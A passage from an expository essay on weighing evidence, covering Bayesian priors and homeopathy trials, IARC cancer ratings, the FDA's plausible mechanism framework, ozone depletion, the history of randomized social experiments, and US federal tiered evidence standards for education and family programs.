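The top row might describe a new drug from a family of drugs known to work, and the bottom row homeopathy. After the same positive trial, the drug very likely works, but homeopathy is still almost certainly useless. The same reasoning let Leibovici reject the result of his own prayer trial without finding a fault in the trial.

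If chance were the only source of error, four positive trials in a row would raise the bottom row to about 87 percent. But the trials might all share some flaw, such as selective publication, that would make them come out positive even if the remedies did nothing. If there is a 1 percent chance of such a flaw, no number of positive trials can multiply the odds by more than 100, and someone who began at 1 in 10,000 can never get beyond about 1 percent.

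The homeopathy trials support this concern about bias. In 1997 Klaus Linde and colleagues pooled 89 placebo-controlled trials of homeopathy and found that the odds of improvement were 2.45 times as high with the remedies (margin of error 2.05 to 2.93). In 2005 Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional medicine, using odds ratios in which a figure below 1 favored the treatment. Among the larger and better-conducted trials, the ratio was 0.88 for homeopathy (0.65 to 1.19) and 0.58 for conventional medicine (0.39 to 0.85), so only conventional medicine still showed a clear benefit. Homeopathy's defenders fairly objected that the result rested on only eight trials and depended on where Shang's team drew the line for "larger". But a reader who took the implausibility of the remedies seriously would already have been suspicious of the 1997 figure.

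The starting probability in this method is hard to choose. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and a homeopath would start much higher. Experts can also be wrong about what is impossible. Until the 1980s, most doctors thought bacteria could not live in stomach acid, so they dismissed the idea that an infection causes most stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who showed that it does, won a Nobel Prize in 2005. A low starting probability is therefore a reason to ask for more and better trials, but setting it at zero would be a mistake because no evidence could then change it.

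### How cancer agencies rate hazards

Regulators often have to judge chemicals that nobody can ethically test on people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes panels that rate three bodies of evidence separately: cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanisms. For mechanisms, the panels look mainly for ten "key characteristics" of known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA, suppressing the immune system or causing chronic inflammation. Since 2019 they have combined the ratings by these main rules:

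| Group | What a panel needs |
|---|---|
| 1, carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A, probably carcinogenic | Two of these: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells |
| 2B, possibly carcinogenic | Any one of those three |
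| 3, not classifiable | None of the above |

In 2023 a panel used the mechanistic route for PFOA, a chemical used to make nonstick coatings. Studies of exposed people gave only limited evidence that it caused cancer, but the evidence in animals was sufficient. There was also strong evidence that, in exposed people, PFOA suppressed the immune system and altered how genes were switched on and off, so the panel put it in Group 1. It placed a related chemical, PFOS, in Group 2B on mechanistic evidence alone.

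Evidence about mechanisms can also lower a substance's cancer rating. Large doses of the sweetener saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, and IARC once listed it as possibly carcinogenic. Researchers then found that the tumors resulted from deposits that form in rats' urine under conditions that do not occur in people. In 1999 IARC moved saccharin to Group 3.

These ratings avoid much of Howick's objection because they indicate only how strong the evidence is that something *can* cause cancer at some dose. Other studies are needed to estimate how many cases it causes. The key characteristics are still not a precise test, since hard exercise also causes oxidative stress, one of the ten, and nobody takes that as a sign that exercise causes cancer.

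### Treatments made for one patient

The US Food and Drug Administration has recently given mechanisms a larger role in approving treatments. The idea arose from treatments for mutations that affect too few patients for a trial. One such patient, a baby known as KJ, was born with CPS1 deficiency, which stops the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. In 2025 doctors treated him with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. There was no control group, but Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies* reports that regulators pointed to the well-known course of the untreated disease, and to tests in which the therapy edited 42 percent of liver cells in mice.

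That November, the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biologics, Vinay Prasad, used the case to propose a new route to approval. Prasad had earlier helped to show how seldom doctors are right to compare a treatment to a parachute. In Prasad and Makary (2025), *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, they were in effect describing a treatment that might deserve the comparison. The agency followed in February 2026 with draft guidance, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). To win approval, a developer would have to do the following:

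1. Identify the genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality that causes the disease.
2. Show that the therapy acts on that cause or on something close to it.
3. Compare treated patients with good records of how the disease develops without treatment.
4. Confirm that the therapy reached its target or made the intended edit.
5. Show that patients did better, or that a biomarker known to predict benefit improved.

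The developer would therefore still need enough evidence about outcomes to make chance an unlikely explanation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) stresses that the draft does not change the legal standard of "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Under this framework, the known course of the disease replaces a randomized control group, as it did for insulin.

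The mechanism matters more when a developer wants to treat people with mutations that no trial included. FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), a second draft guidance issued in October, describes how one application could cover many versions of a therapy. The developer would define in advance how the versions may differ. According to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*, a new version within those limits would need laboratory tests of its safety and activity, but no further clinical trials. Inferring from earlier versions that a new one will work is a fairly small step, since only the part that finds the mutation changes. The inference is less secure for safety, because that part also determines where in the genome unintended edits might occur.

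Both drafts are non-binding. Makary and Prasad left the agency in the spring of 2026, but BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* reports that their successors have continued the work. In October the successors also began a broader review of evidence for rare-disease drugs. Comments on the review are due by December 11, 2026, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A "Fit-for-Purpose" Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

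Most critics accept the framework for diseases like KJ's but disagree about how far to extend it. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support it for mutations that affect one patient or a few. But they point out that Prasad and Makary also suggested using it for common diseases, and that a senior official later said the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare ones. They worry that such broad use could inappropriately lower the standard of approval. Common diseases usually have several causes and an unpredictable course, which makes both the mechanism and comparisons with past patients less reliable as evidence. Researchers can also usually find enough patients for a randomized trial.

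Patient groups have the opposite concern. Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports their fear that the rule meant to protect patients could exclude many of them, because few rare diseases have a well-documented natural course. But relaxing the rule would be risky. If the records are old, treated patients may do better than the patients in them only because general care has improved. ISPE (2026), an international society of researchers who study drugs in everyday use, suggested that the agency ask for contemporary records.

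The agency is also relying less on repeated trials for ordinary drugs, for which it traditionally expected two. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that a June 2026 draft makes the default a single trial with confirmatory evidence, which can include evidence about mechanisms. In the Bayes calculation, a strong mechanism raises the starting probability, so one positive trial can be enough, though it would not be for a drug with a doubtful mechanism.

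### The ozone layer

Sometimes neither a trial nor a comparison group is possible. There is only one atmosphere, for example. In the 1970s, governments had to decide whether to protect its ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, before anyone had seen the damage.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, valued because they hardly react with anything. James Lovelock had measured them in the air, even over remote oceans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what became of them. They reasoned that nothing in the lower atmosphere would break the gases down, so they would drift up to the stratosphere over decades, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Chlorine then reacts with ozone:

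Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone due to CFCs, and manufacturers called the theory unproven. But scientists could check the links in the theory separately. They measured the reaction rates in laboratories, and within a few years instruments on balloons had found both CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere. The theory also gave a reason not to wait, because CFCs last for many decades and ozone loss would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

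Governments acted first on spray cans, which had easy substitutes. Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and the United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. Most other countries did little, and the use of CFCs in refrigeration and foam continued to grow.

Meanwhile the predicted size of the ozone loss kept changing. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 percent. Its estimate rose to more than 16 percent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. The rise came partly from a laboratory measurement in 1977, which showed that one reaction ran much faster than chemists had assumed. After the same correction, models predicted for a time that supersonic aircraft, whose exhaust was another suspected threat, would slightly *increase* ozone. Scientists had good evidence that chlorine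 destroys ozone, but their estimates of the total effect depended on dozens of interacting reactions.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. The 1974 theory implied a slow, worldwide loss, mostly at high altitude, but this loss occurred over Antarctica, lower down, and only in spring. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the missing step in 1986. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, chemical reactions on cloud particles release chlorine from compounds that normally hold it in a harmless form, and when the sun returns in spring the chlorine destroys ozone very quickly. The forecast was wrong because it left out a pathway, as Howick's argument would lead one to expect, but that pathway made the harm worse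 instead of canceling it.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute during the negotiations, and the delegates relied mainly on predictions for the ozone layer as a whole. That same month, research aircraft flying through the hole made the decisive measurements, which showed that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs altogether.

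## How did the medical model reach public policy, and did it begin in medicine?

Governments can often run trials of job schemes, reading programs and reminder letters, though nobody could run one on the ozone layer. Evidence-based policy got its name and several of its institutions from medicine. Its supporters usually present its method as coming from medicine too, but social scientists were running randomized experiments decades before anyone spoke of evidence-based medicine.

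### Britain: from a white paper to What Works centers

Tony Blair's Labour Party won the 1997 election with a manifesto that said "what counts is what works". In March 1999 his government published *Modernising Government*, a white paper (a statement of planned policy), which called for policies shaped by evidence instead of short-term pressures. It did not rank kinds of study or require trials. That year the government also set up the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) to advise the health service on which treatments to offer.

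Medicine's methods reached social policy partly through people who had worked in both fields. In the early 1980s the sociologist Ann Oakley worked at the Oxford research unit run by Iain Chalmers, who later helped found the Cochrane Collaboration. She also ran a randomized trial of social support for pregnant women. In 1993 her own unit in London began collecting sound evaluations of education and welfare programs. This work grew into the EPPI-Centre (Evidence for Policy and Practice Information and Co-ordinating Centre), which adapted Cochrane's review procedure to health promotion and later to schools. Its researchers also changed the procedure. When they reviewed programs to get children to eat more fruit and vegetables, they read the trials alongside studies of what children thought about food, and used the children's views to help explain why some programs had worked better.

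The Behavioural Insights Team, a Cabinet Office group that applied psychology to government services, made the most explicit appeal to medicine. In *Test, Learn, Adapt*, Haynes, Service and colleagues (2012) recalled that some doctors had once resisted trials because they trusted their own judgment, and warned officials against the same mistake. They also retold the stories of steroids for head injuries and of prison visits for teenagers. Two of the four authors had relevant backgrounds: Ben Goldacre had trained as a doctor, and David Torgerson directed a university trials unit.

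They also described British trials, including one in which the team randomly assigned people with unpaid court fines to receive no text message, a standard reminder, or a reminder with their name, the amount they owed, or both. Reminders worked, and in a second trial of 3,633 people, messages with the person's name raised the average amount repaid by more than 30 percent. The courts already recorded payments, so the trials cost little beyond staff time. In an earlier trial, in 2003, the Department for Work and Pensions tested extra support for people on Incapacity Benefit, at an average cost of £1,400, and saved money by finding that it did no better than the usual service.

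In 2013 the government launched a network of What Works centers to collect and publish such findings. NICE was a member, and new centers covered subjects such as crime and local economic growth. The network also included the Education Endowment Foundation, founded in 2011, which pays for trials in schools. Teachers can look up an approach such as tutoring on the foundation's website and see its cost, its average effect in months of progress, and a rating of the evidence in padlocks.

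Copying the method did not guarantee the foundation clear answers. In 2019 Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis examined 141 large trials commissioned by the foundation and an American counterpart. The average gain was 0.06 of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 52nd percentile. The typical margin of error was about 0.15 either way, which meant that many of the trials could not show whether a program was modestly useful or useless.

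### The Campbell Collaboration and the American coalition

Chalmers also helped take Cochrane's model abroad. After a planning meeting in London in 1999, researchers founded the Campbell Collaboration in Philadelphia in February 2000, to do for education, crime and social welfare what Cochrane did for health care. They closely copied Cochrane's organization and review procedure. One of the first reviews was Anthony Petrosino's work on prison visits. But they named the collaboration after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who had promoted social experiments since the 1960s.

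In 2001 Jon Baron founded the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy in Washington to persuade Congress and federal agencies to favor programs that had succeeded in rigorous trials. In 2003 the Coalition wrote a guide for the US Department of Education on how to recognize trustworthy research. The Coalition used hormone therapy as an example to warn schools against trusting studies of teaching methods that compared groups without random assignment. Five years later, Miguel Hernán's reanalysis made that example less clear-cut.

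### Trials in poor countries

In the mid-1990s the American economist Michael Kremer began working with a charity in Kenya that was giving schools supplies, including flip charts for science, mathematics and other subjects. Pupils in schools that already had flip charts scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than pupils elsewhere, even after adjustment for other differences. But when Kremer and his colleagues compared schools randomly assigned to receive the charts with schools that were not, they found no effect on scores.

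In 2003 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan set up a center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, now called J-PAL, to run such trials and promote their use. Haynes and colleagues describe a tutoring trial in India in which the researchers avoided leaving any school out. Almost 200 schools were each randomly assigned a tutor for either the third or the fourth grade. The tutors were local women paid a fraction of a teacher's salary. The researchers then compared third graders in schools with a third-grade tutor to those in schools with a fourth-grade tutor. Test scores rose significantly, particularly in mathematics, and the program expanded across India.

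These economists also pointed to medicine. *When Did Social Experimentation Turn Into Social Science?* (Neuwinger, 2025) quotes Duflo and Kremer's hope that trials could "revolutionize social policy" as they had revolutionized medicine. In 2019 Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer won the Nobel prize in economics for their experimental approach to reducing poverty.

### Who randomized first?

Oakley had already objected to the idea that trials belonged to medicine. In *Experimentation and social interventions* (1998), she complained that social scientists who thought trials unsuitable for their subject had forgotten that subject's history. The philosopher Charles Peirce used randomization in psychology experiments in the 1880s. A 1923 textbook on experiments in education told researchers to shuffle the names of their subjects and draw half at random. By 1931 at least 26 American universities offered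 courses in experimental sociology.

Forsetlund, Chalmers and Bjørndal (2007), in *When Was Random Allocation First Used To Generate Comparison Groups*, checked the social and educational studies that historians had cited as early randomized trials and found that they were not randomized. Most of the researchers had matched people on relevant characteristics instead. The earliest description of random assignment that Forsetlund and colleagues could find in such a study dated from 1928. According to *When was randomisation first used in educational research?*, the researcher in that study had actually assigned participants by alternation, which makes a 1931 experiment in student counseling by Jack Walters a strong contender for the first randomized trial in education.

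It is not clear that randomized trials began in medicine. The World Bank's *History of randomized control trials* dates proper randomized trials in medicine, psychology and agriculture to the 1920s. The famous streptomycin trial came twenty years later.

The fields also overlapped. Richard Cabot, a doctor, planned what *Between medicine and criminology* describes as the first randomized trial in criminology. In the late 1930s his team paired 650 boys from two Massachusetts towns, matching them on 142 characteristics, and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would have a counselor. The counselors visited the boys' homes for years, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many boys to summer camps. In the 1970s Joan McCord traced the men. Two-thirds of those who had been in the program said it had helped them, but as a group they were more likely than their matched partners to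 have committed repeated crimes, shown signs of alcoholism or died young.

### Experiments with income

The American government began paying for large social experiments during the War on Poverty of the 1960s. The best known tested a negative income tax, under which a family with no earnings receives a guaranteed sum, and loses part of it for each dollar it earns:

payment = guarantee − (tax rate × earnings)

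With a guarantee of $3,000 and a rate of 50 percent, a family that earned $2,000 would receive $2,000 more, and payments would stop at earnings of $6,000. Critics feared that people would stop working. Heather Ross, a graduate student in economics, proposed testing this. From 1968 to 1972, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand low-income families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania to different guarantees and rates, or to a control group. Husbands who received the payments worked only slightly fewer hours, while wives reduced their paid work more.

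More experiments followed, on housing allowances, health insurance and help for former prisoners. Oakley reports that Robert Boruch, who later helped found the Campbell Collaboration, listed 83 randomized field experiments in social policy in 1974 and 245 in 1978.

She says enthusiasm then faded mainly because many programs turned out to have almost no effect and politicians grew tired of waiting for results. The income experiments illustrate both problems. Congress had dropped the main proposal for a guaranteed income by the end of 1972, before the New Jersey researchers published their final results. Early findings from a larger experiment in Seattle and Denver later suggested that the payments broke up marriages, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the senator who had been the leading champion of a guaranteed income, withdrew his support. Other researchers disputed the finding in a reanalysis,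 but not until 1990.

Trials continued in a less visible form. In the 1980s, states that wanted to depart from federal welfare rules had to test their changes by experiment. Commercial research firms did much of the work, and according to Neuwinger, leading academic economists looked down on it. James Heckman and his followers thought that good statistical models made most trials unnecessary, a view that Robert LaLonde's test of job-training estimates challenged.

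Neuwinger argues that evidence-based medicine changed this in the 1990s by giving trials the prestige of science. He points to a change in vocabulary, from "social experiment" to the medical term "randomised controlled trial". Word counts cannot establish the cause, but the argument fits the advocates' behavior. American reformers cited drug trials when they could have cited the New Jersey experiment. But Neuwinger goes too far in calling medicine a latecomer. In 1954, fourteen years before the New Jersey experiment began, investigators randomly assigned about 400,000 American children to a polio vaccine or a placebo.

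### What medicine took from social science

Donald Campbell's main contribution was a systematic way to question a result. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and quasi-experimental designs for research*, listed twelve threats to validity and marked which research designs were open to each. One threat was history, meaning something else happening at the same time. Another was regression to the mean, in which people or places chosen because they are doing unusually badly tend to improve anyway.

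In his 1969 article "Reforms as Experiments", Campbell applied the list to a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But he had ordered it because 1955 was an exceptionally bad year, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat without it. Campbell wanted officials to compare several years before and after a reform, look at neighboring states, and assign reforms at random where they could. He thought they avoided such tests because they had staked their reputations on success, and he urged them to commit to solving the problem rather than to one solution.

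Medicine's first hierarchy of evidence, the Canadian Task Force's ranking of 1979, resembles this list in favoring designs that rule out more alternative explanations. Blunt says that clinical epidemiology "inherited" its approach to appraising research partly from Campbell and Stanley, along with Cochrane and others, but he offers no proof that the task force used the list. Campbell and Stanley wrote for people designing studies, not for readers ranking them, and warned against relying on "speciously convenient" tables.

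Other borrowings are easier to document. Gene Glass, an education researcher, coined the word "meta-analysis" in 1976, and he and Mary Lee Smith soon used the method to combine hundreds of studies of psychotherapy. Cochrane's reviewers now use meta-analysis routinely.

Social science also produced its own ranking of evidence. In 1997 Lawrence Sherman and colleagues at the University of Maryland reviewed crime prevention for Congress and scored each evaluation from 1 to 5. A simple correlation scored 1, a before-and-after comparison with a similar area scored 3, and a randomized trial scored 5. The scale drew on the work of Campbell and his later collaborator Thomas Cook, rather than on the medical hierarchies it resembles. Britain's What Works center for local economic growth uses a version of it.

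### Whose question does the trial answer?

Doctors and patients usually agree that they want the patient to recover. In *The Politics of Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2016), the political scientist Paul Cairney argues that such agreement is rare in policy. Ministers have too little time to consider all the evidence, so they rely on trusted advisers, firm beliefs and emotion. Power is also spread over many bodies, so researchers have no single decision-maker to whom they can present their findings. A year later, he and Kathryn Oliver pointed out that the medical model itself involves a political preference. If a trial tested one fixed program, its supporters will want every town to deliver it in exactly that form, which takes the decision away from local councils and service users.

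Justin Parkhurst, in *The Politics of Evidence* (2017), separates two kinds of bias. Technical bias means using evidence badly, for instance by citing only the favorable studies. Issue bias means using evidence in a way that favors some concerns over others without anyone openly choosing between them. A ranking of methods protects against technical bias but can cause issue bias. Suppose a government wants to help poor children and will pay only for programs with a successful trial behind them. Researchers can assign 500 families to parenting classes and measure the results within a year, but they would find it much harder to test a change in national tax or housing policy. The classes may get the money because they were easier to study, even if the other policies would have done more good. Parkhurst wants officials to ask first which evidence is relevant to the public's goals, and then to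 judge its quality by methods suited to the question, without lowering their standards.

One of the trials in *Test, Learn, Adapt* shows how much can depend on the choice of outcome. British jobseekers on benefits had to sign on in person every two weeks. The Department for Work and Pensions compared this with less demanding arrangements, such as signing on by telephone, in a trial of more than 60,000 people. In the groups large enough to give reliable results, people took longer to find work under the easier arrangements, and the department kept the old rule. The trial gave good evidence about speed, but it did not settle how to weigh a faster return to work against the burden on claimants, or whether people who took longer might have found better jobs.

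Advocates reply that governments experiment on people all the time and fail to learn from it. Oakley thought that trials protect the public from this uncontrolled experimentation. She also suspected the motives of some critics, since people tended to turn to other methods after a trial had found that their program did not work. Haynes and colleagues dispute the charge that withholding a program from a control group is unfair, noting that governments often introduce programs region by region anyway. They also cite a trial in which the control group was better off, because adults who were paid to attend literacy classes went to about two fewer classes per term than those who were not.

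These are good replies to people who think social programs are too complicated to test, or that testing them is unethical. They are weaker against Parkhurst, because a government could run every trial well and still choose its questions by what is easy to randomize. Advocates can point out that researchers have tested some very large questions. From 1974 to 1982 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, randomly assigned families to health insurance plans that ranged from free care to plans under which they paid most of the cost up to a limit. People who had to pay used roughly 20 to 30 percent less care, and the average participant's health was about the same. But free care did improve some conditions, including high blood pressure, mainly among the poorest and sickest. An official who wanted to contain costs and one who wanted to protect the poor could both cite the experiment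 without disagreeing about its results.

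## How do US federal laws and grant programs grade evidence?

American reformers wanted trial results to decide which programs received public money. Since 2002, Congress has written several standards of evidence into law, mostly for schools and family services. Most, though not the first, are tiered evidence standards, which tie funding or approval to graded levels of evidence.

### "Scientifically based research"

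President George W. Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act in January 2002. The act used the phrase "scientifically based research" more than a hundred times, and schools had to spend much of their federal money on methods based on such research. Congress defined the phrase with a list of features, including careful measurement, peer review and "a preference for random-assignment experiments".

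The definition described research in general and did not require tests of particular programs, so a publisher could sell an untested reading course by citing good studies of phonics, the teaching of letter sounds. Reading First, a program created by the Act, gave schools about $1 billion a year for reading instruction based on scientific research. A federal evaluation in 2008 found that teachers spent more time on the recommended methods but found no significant improvement in pupils' reading comprehension.

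### How the What Works Clearinghouse rates a study

Also in 2002, Congress created the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The institute set up the What Works Clearinghouse, whose reviewers rate individual studies and publish the results for schools. Suppose that researchers randomly assign 1,000 struggling readers, 500 to tutoring and 500 to ordinary lessons, and test them a year later. A reviewer would take this invented study through three steps:

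1. Assignment. The researchers used chance, so the study can still earn the top rating, "meets standards without reservations". If teachers had picked the pupils for tutoring, the study would be a quasi-experiment and could at best meet standards "with reservations".
2. Attrition, the loss of participants. Only 430 of the tutored pupils and 370 of the others take the final test. Overall attrition is 20 percent. Differential attrition, which the What Works Clearinghouse (2015) defines as the difference in attrition between the groups, is 26 − 14 = 12 percentage points. When a fifth of the pupils are missing, reviewers accept a difference of about 5 points, or about 10 if they have reason to think that pupils left for reasons unrelated to the program. This study fails either test and loses its chance of the top rating.
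3. Baseline equivalence. The reviewer compares the earlier scores of the 800 pupils who remain. A difference of up to 0.05 standard deviations is acceptable, and one of up to 0.25 is acceptable if the researchers adjust for it. Here the tutored pupils started 0.12 ahead and the researchers adjusted, so the study meets standards with reservations.

If the groups had lost 19 and 21 percent of their pupils, the study would have received the top rating without the third step. The rating describes how well the researchers conducted the study, so a trial that shows tutoring doesn't work can also receive it.

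These limits come from a model of how much bias the missing pupils could cause. The HHS Office of Population Affairs (2023) uses the same limits when it reviews programs to prevent teenage pregnancy. Fixed limits leave less room for judgment than GRADE's categories of "serious" and "very serious" problems. But a trial just over a limit can be rated differently from one just under it, even though it is hardly worse. By April 2023, reviewers had rated 3,871 studies, and 42 percent met the standards with or without reservations (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024, *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund*).

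### The four tiers of the Every Student Succeeds Act

The Every Student Succeeds Act replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015. In its definition, which Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) reproduces, an activity is "evidence-based" if it meets one of four standards:

- Strong evidence: at least one well-designed and well-implemented experimental study.
- Moderate evidence: at least one such quasi-experimental study.
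- Promising evidence: at least one such correlational study, with statistical controls for selection bias.
- Demonstrates a rationale: good research or a positive evaluation suggests that the activity is likely to help, and somebody keeps studying its effects.

For the top three tiers, the study must also show a statistically significant improvement in a relevant outcome. The definition sets no minimum size for the improvement or the study.

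States must set aside 7 percent of Title I, the main federal aid for schools with many poor children, to improve low-performing schools. Schools can spend this money, more than $1 billion a year, only on activities in the top three evidence tiers. The *ESSA evidence provisions explainer* (2016) adds that seven competitive grant programs can give such activities priority. For other funds, the fourth tier is usually enough where the law mentions evidence.

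A district could meet the fourth tier with a diagram of how tutoring should lead to better reading, some research that supports it, and a plan to measure the results. This lets schools try untested ideas, but it excludes very little, since almost anyone selling a program can supply a rationale. The top tier was much more selective, and Education Week (2016) reported that very few models for improving whole schools had yet reached it.

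### Home visiting, foster care and innovation grants

Congress had already used tiers of evidence in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which created a program of home visits by nurses and other trained visitors to expectant mothers and families with young children. States must spend at least 75 percent of their grants on approved models. They can spend the rest on promising new approaches if they evaluate them rigorously.

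The Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018 applied a similar idea to foster care. Until then, the main federal child welfare fund paid mostly for children already removed from their homes. Under the new law, it also pays part of the cost of parenting programs, mental health care and drug treatment that might keep a family together, if the program has a high enough rating. The federal share was half at first, and Congress scheduled it to rise in October 2026 to the rate each state receives for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes.

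The Investing in Innovation Fund, or i3, tied the size of a grant to the evidence behind the proposal. An applicant with an untested idea could win a small grant, and one with good earlier studies could win a large one. The Department of Education awarded 172 of these grants to school districts, universities and nonprofit organizations from 2010 to 2016. Every grantee had to pay an independent evaluator, and those who showed good results could apply for a larger grant. The fund's successor, Education Innovation and Research, has kept this structure, with recent grants of up to about $4 million, $8 million and $15 million for the three tiers.

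| Program | Tiers and tests | Money attached |
|---|---|---|
| Every Student Succeeds Act | Strong: one experiment. Moderate: one quasi-experiment. Promising: one correlational study with controls. Rationale: supporting research and continuing study | Upper three tiers required for 7 percent of Title I, and can earn priority in seven grant programs |
| Home visiting | Approved: one good study with benefits in two areas, such as child health and parenting, or two with benefits in the same area. Promising: no proof yet, but a rigorous evaluation | At least 75 percent of a state's grant for approved models, up to 25 percent for promising ones |
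| Family First | Well-supported: two rigorous studies, one showing benefits a year after treatment ends. Supported: one, with benefits after six months. Promising: one sound study with a comparison group | Federal government pays part of the cost, and at least half the spending must be on well-supported programs |
| Investing in Innovation | Scale-up: strong earlier evidence. Validation: moderate evidence. Development: a promising idea | Up to $50 million, up to $30 million, and $2 million to $5 million |

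The same word can mean different things in different programs. A reading course can be "strong" under the education law after one trial that lasted a few months, while a parenting program needs a second study and lasting benefits to reach the top tier of Family First. Some large programs have no standard. America Forward's *Setting the Right Standard* (2026) notes that the main federal law on job training does not define "evidence-based", and that a bill that nearly passed would have adopted the education law's definition.

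### Evaluation without a ranking

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act, requires each major federal agency to appoint an evaluation officer, list the questions it most needs to answer, and publish a yearly plan for evaluating its programs. The Act defines evaluation broadly, as the systematic collection and analysis of data to assess whether programs are effective and efficient, and does not rank methods. An agency can comply with a trial, a survey or a study of how staff run a program, depending on the question. This avoids steering money toward whatever is easiest to randomize, but the Act also doesn't cut a program's funding for a weak evaluation or poor results.

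Private donors also choose between grading evidence and weighing it another way. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy founded by John and Laura Arnold, took on the work of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy in 2015. It has published tiered ratings of social programs, with the top tier reserved for programs with large, lasting effects found in more than one trial or site. It also pays for new trials, including some of programs that are expanding after an earlier success.

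GiveWell, an American organization that recommends charities, estimates how much good a donation will do per dollar and compares that with giving poor people the cash. Weak evidence lowers the estimate but doesn't disqualify the charity. In the 1990s, for example, Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel gave deworming pills to pupils in Kenyan schools, and follow-up studies found that the treated children earned more as adults. GiveWell doubted that other studies would find such a large effect, so its model counted only about 13 percent of it. The pills were so cheap that GiveWell still recommended deworming charities for years. Unlike a tier system, in which a program either qualifies or doesn't, GiveWell's method can reflect degrees of doubt. However, the result depends heavily on numbers such as the 13 percent, which are partly guesses.

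### What happened to the innovation fund's projects?

Goodson and colleagues examined the 148 i3 grants whose evaluations were finished in time. They counted a project as a success if it significantly improved at least one outcome for students and worsened none. By that measure 39 projects succeeded, or 26 percent:

| Grant type | Projects evaluated | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | 9 | 5 | 56 percent |
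| Validation | 40 | 19 | 48 percent |
| Development | 99 | 15 | 15 percent |

Projects with good earlier evidence succeeded more than three times as often as new ideas, so the tiers apparently helped to predict which projects would work. Part of the difference arose because 36 of the 148 evaluations did not meet the Clearinghouse's standards, so those projects could not count as successes even if they had helped students. Nearly all of the 36 were for Development grants. But even if all of them had been, excluding them would raise the success rate for Development grants to only 24 percent (15 of 63). The larger grants also paid for larger studies, which can detect smaller effects, and this may explain some of the remaining gap.

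Good earlier evidence does not guarantee later success. About half of the projects in the upper two tiers did not repeat their earlier success. A large trial of home visiting, reported in 2019, also had modest results. Researchers randomly assigned 4,229 families to receive either one of four approved models or information about other local services. When the children were about 15 months old, 4 of the 12 main outcomes had improved significantly, and the effects were mostly small.

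The fund paid for trials partly to find out which ideas did not work, so a 26 percent success rate is less poor than it may sound. It was fairly good at finding this out, since 76 percent of its evaluations met the Clearinghouse's standards, compared with 42 percent of all the studies the Clearinghouse had rated. The fund was less good at testing programs at full size. About two-thirds of the Scale-up projects left a fairly large number of participating schools, teachers or students out of the evaluation, often without explaining why.

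### Did the tiers change spending?

In the innovation fund, the upper two tiers received a third of the grants but 73 percent of the money. Of the successful Development and Validation projects, 38 percent later won a grant in the next tier.

But the fund spent about $200 million a year, while Title I cost about $14 billion. In 2013 Peter Orszag and John Bridgeland, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Bush, estimated that less than 1 percent of federal spending had even basic evidence behind it. The 2015 education law extended the tiers to more money, but most of it requires no more than the fourth tier. A district can therefore often keep buying what it bought before and write a rationale for it. The home visiting and Family First rules restrict spending more, because a state that chooses an unapproved program can lose federal support for it.

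### Can one old trial qualify a program?

The education law's definition requires "at least 1" study and sets no time limit. Suppose researchers run ten trials of a useless program, each with a 2.5 percent chance of a falsely favorable result. The chance that at least one trial will qualify the program as "strong" is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. Under the statute's wording, the unfavorable trials would not disqualify it.

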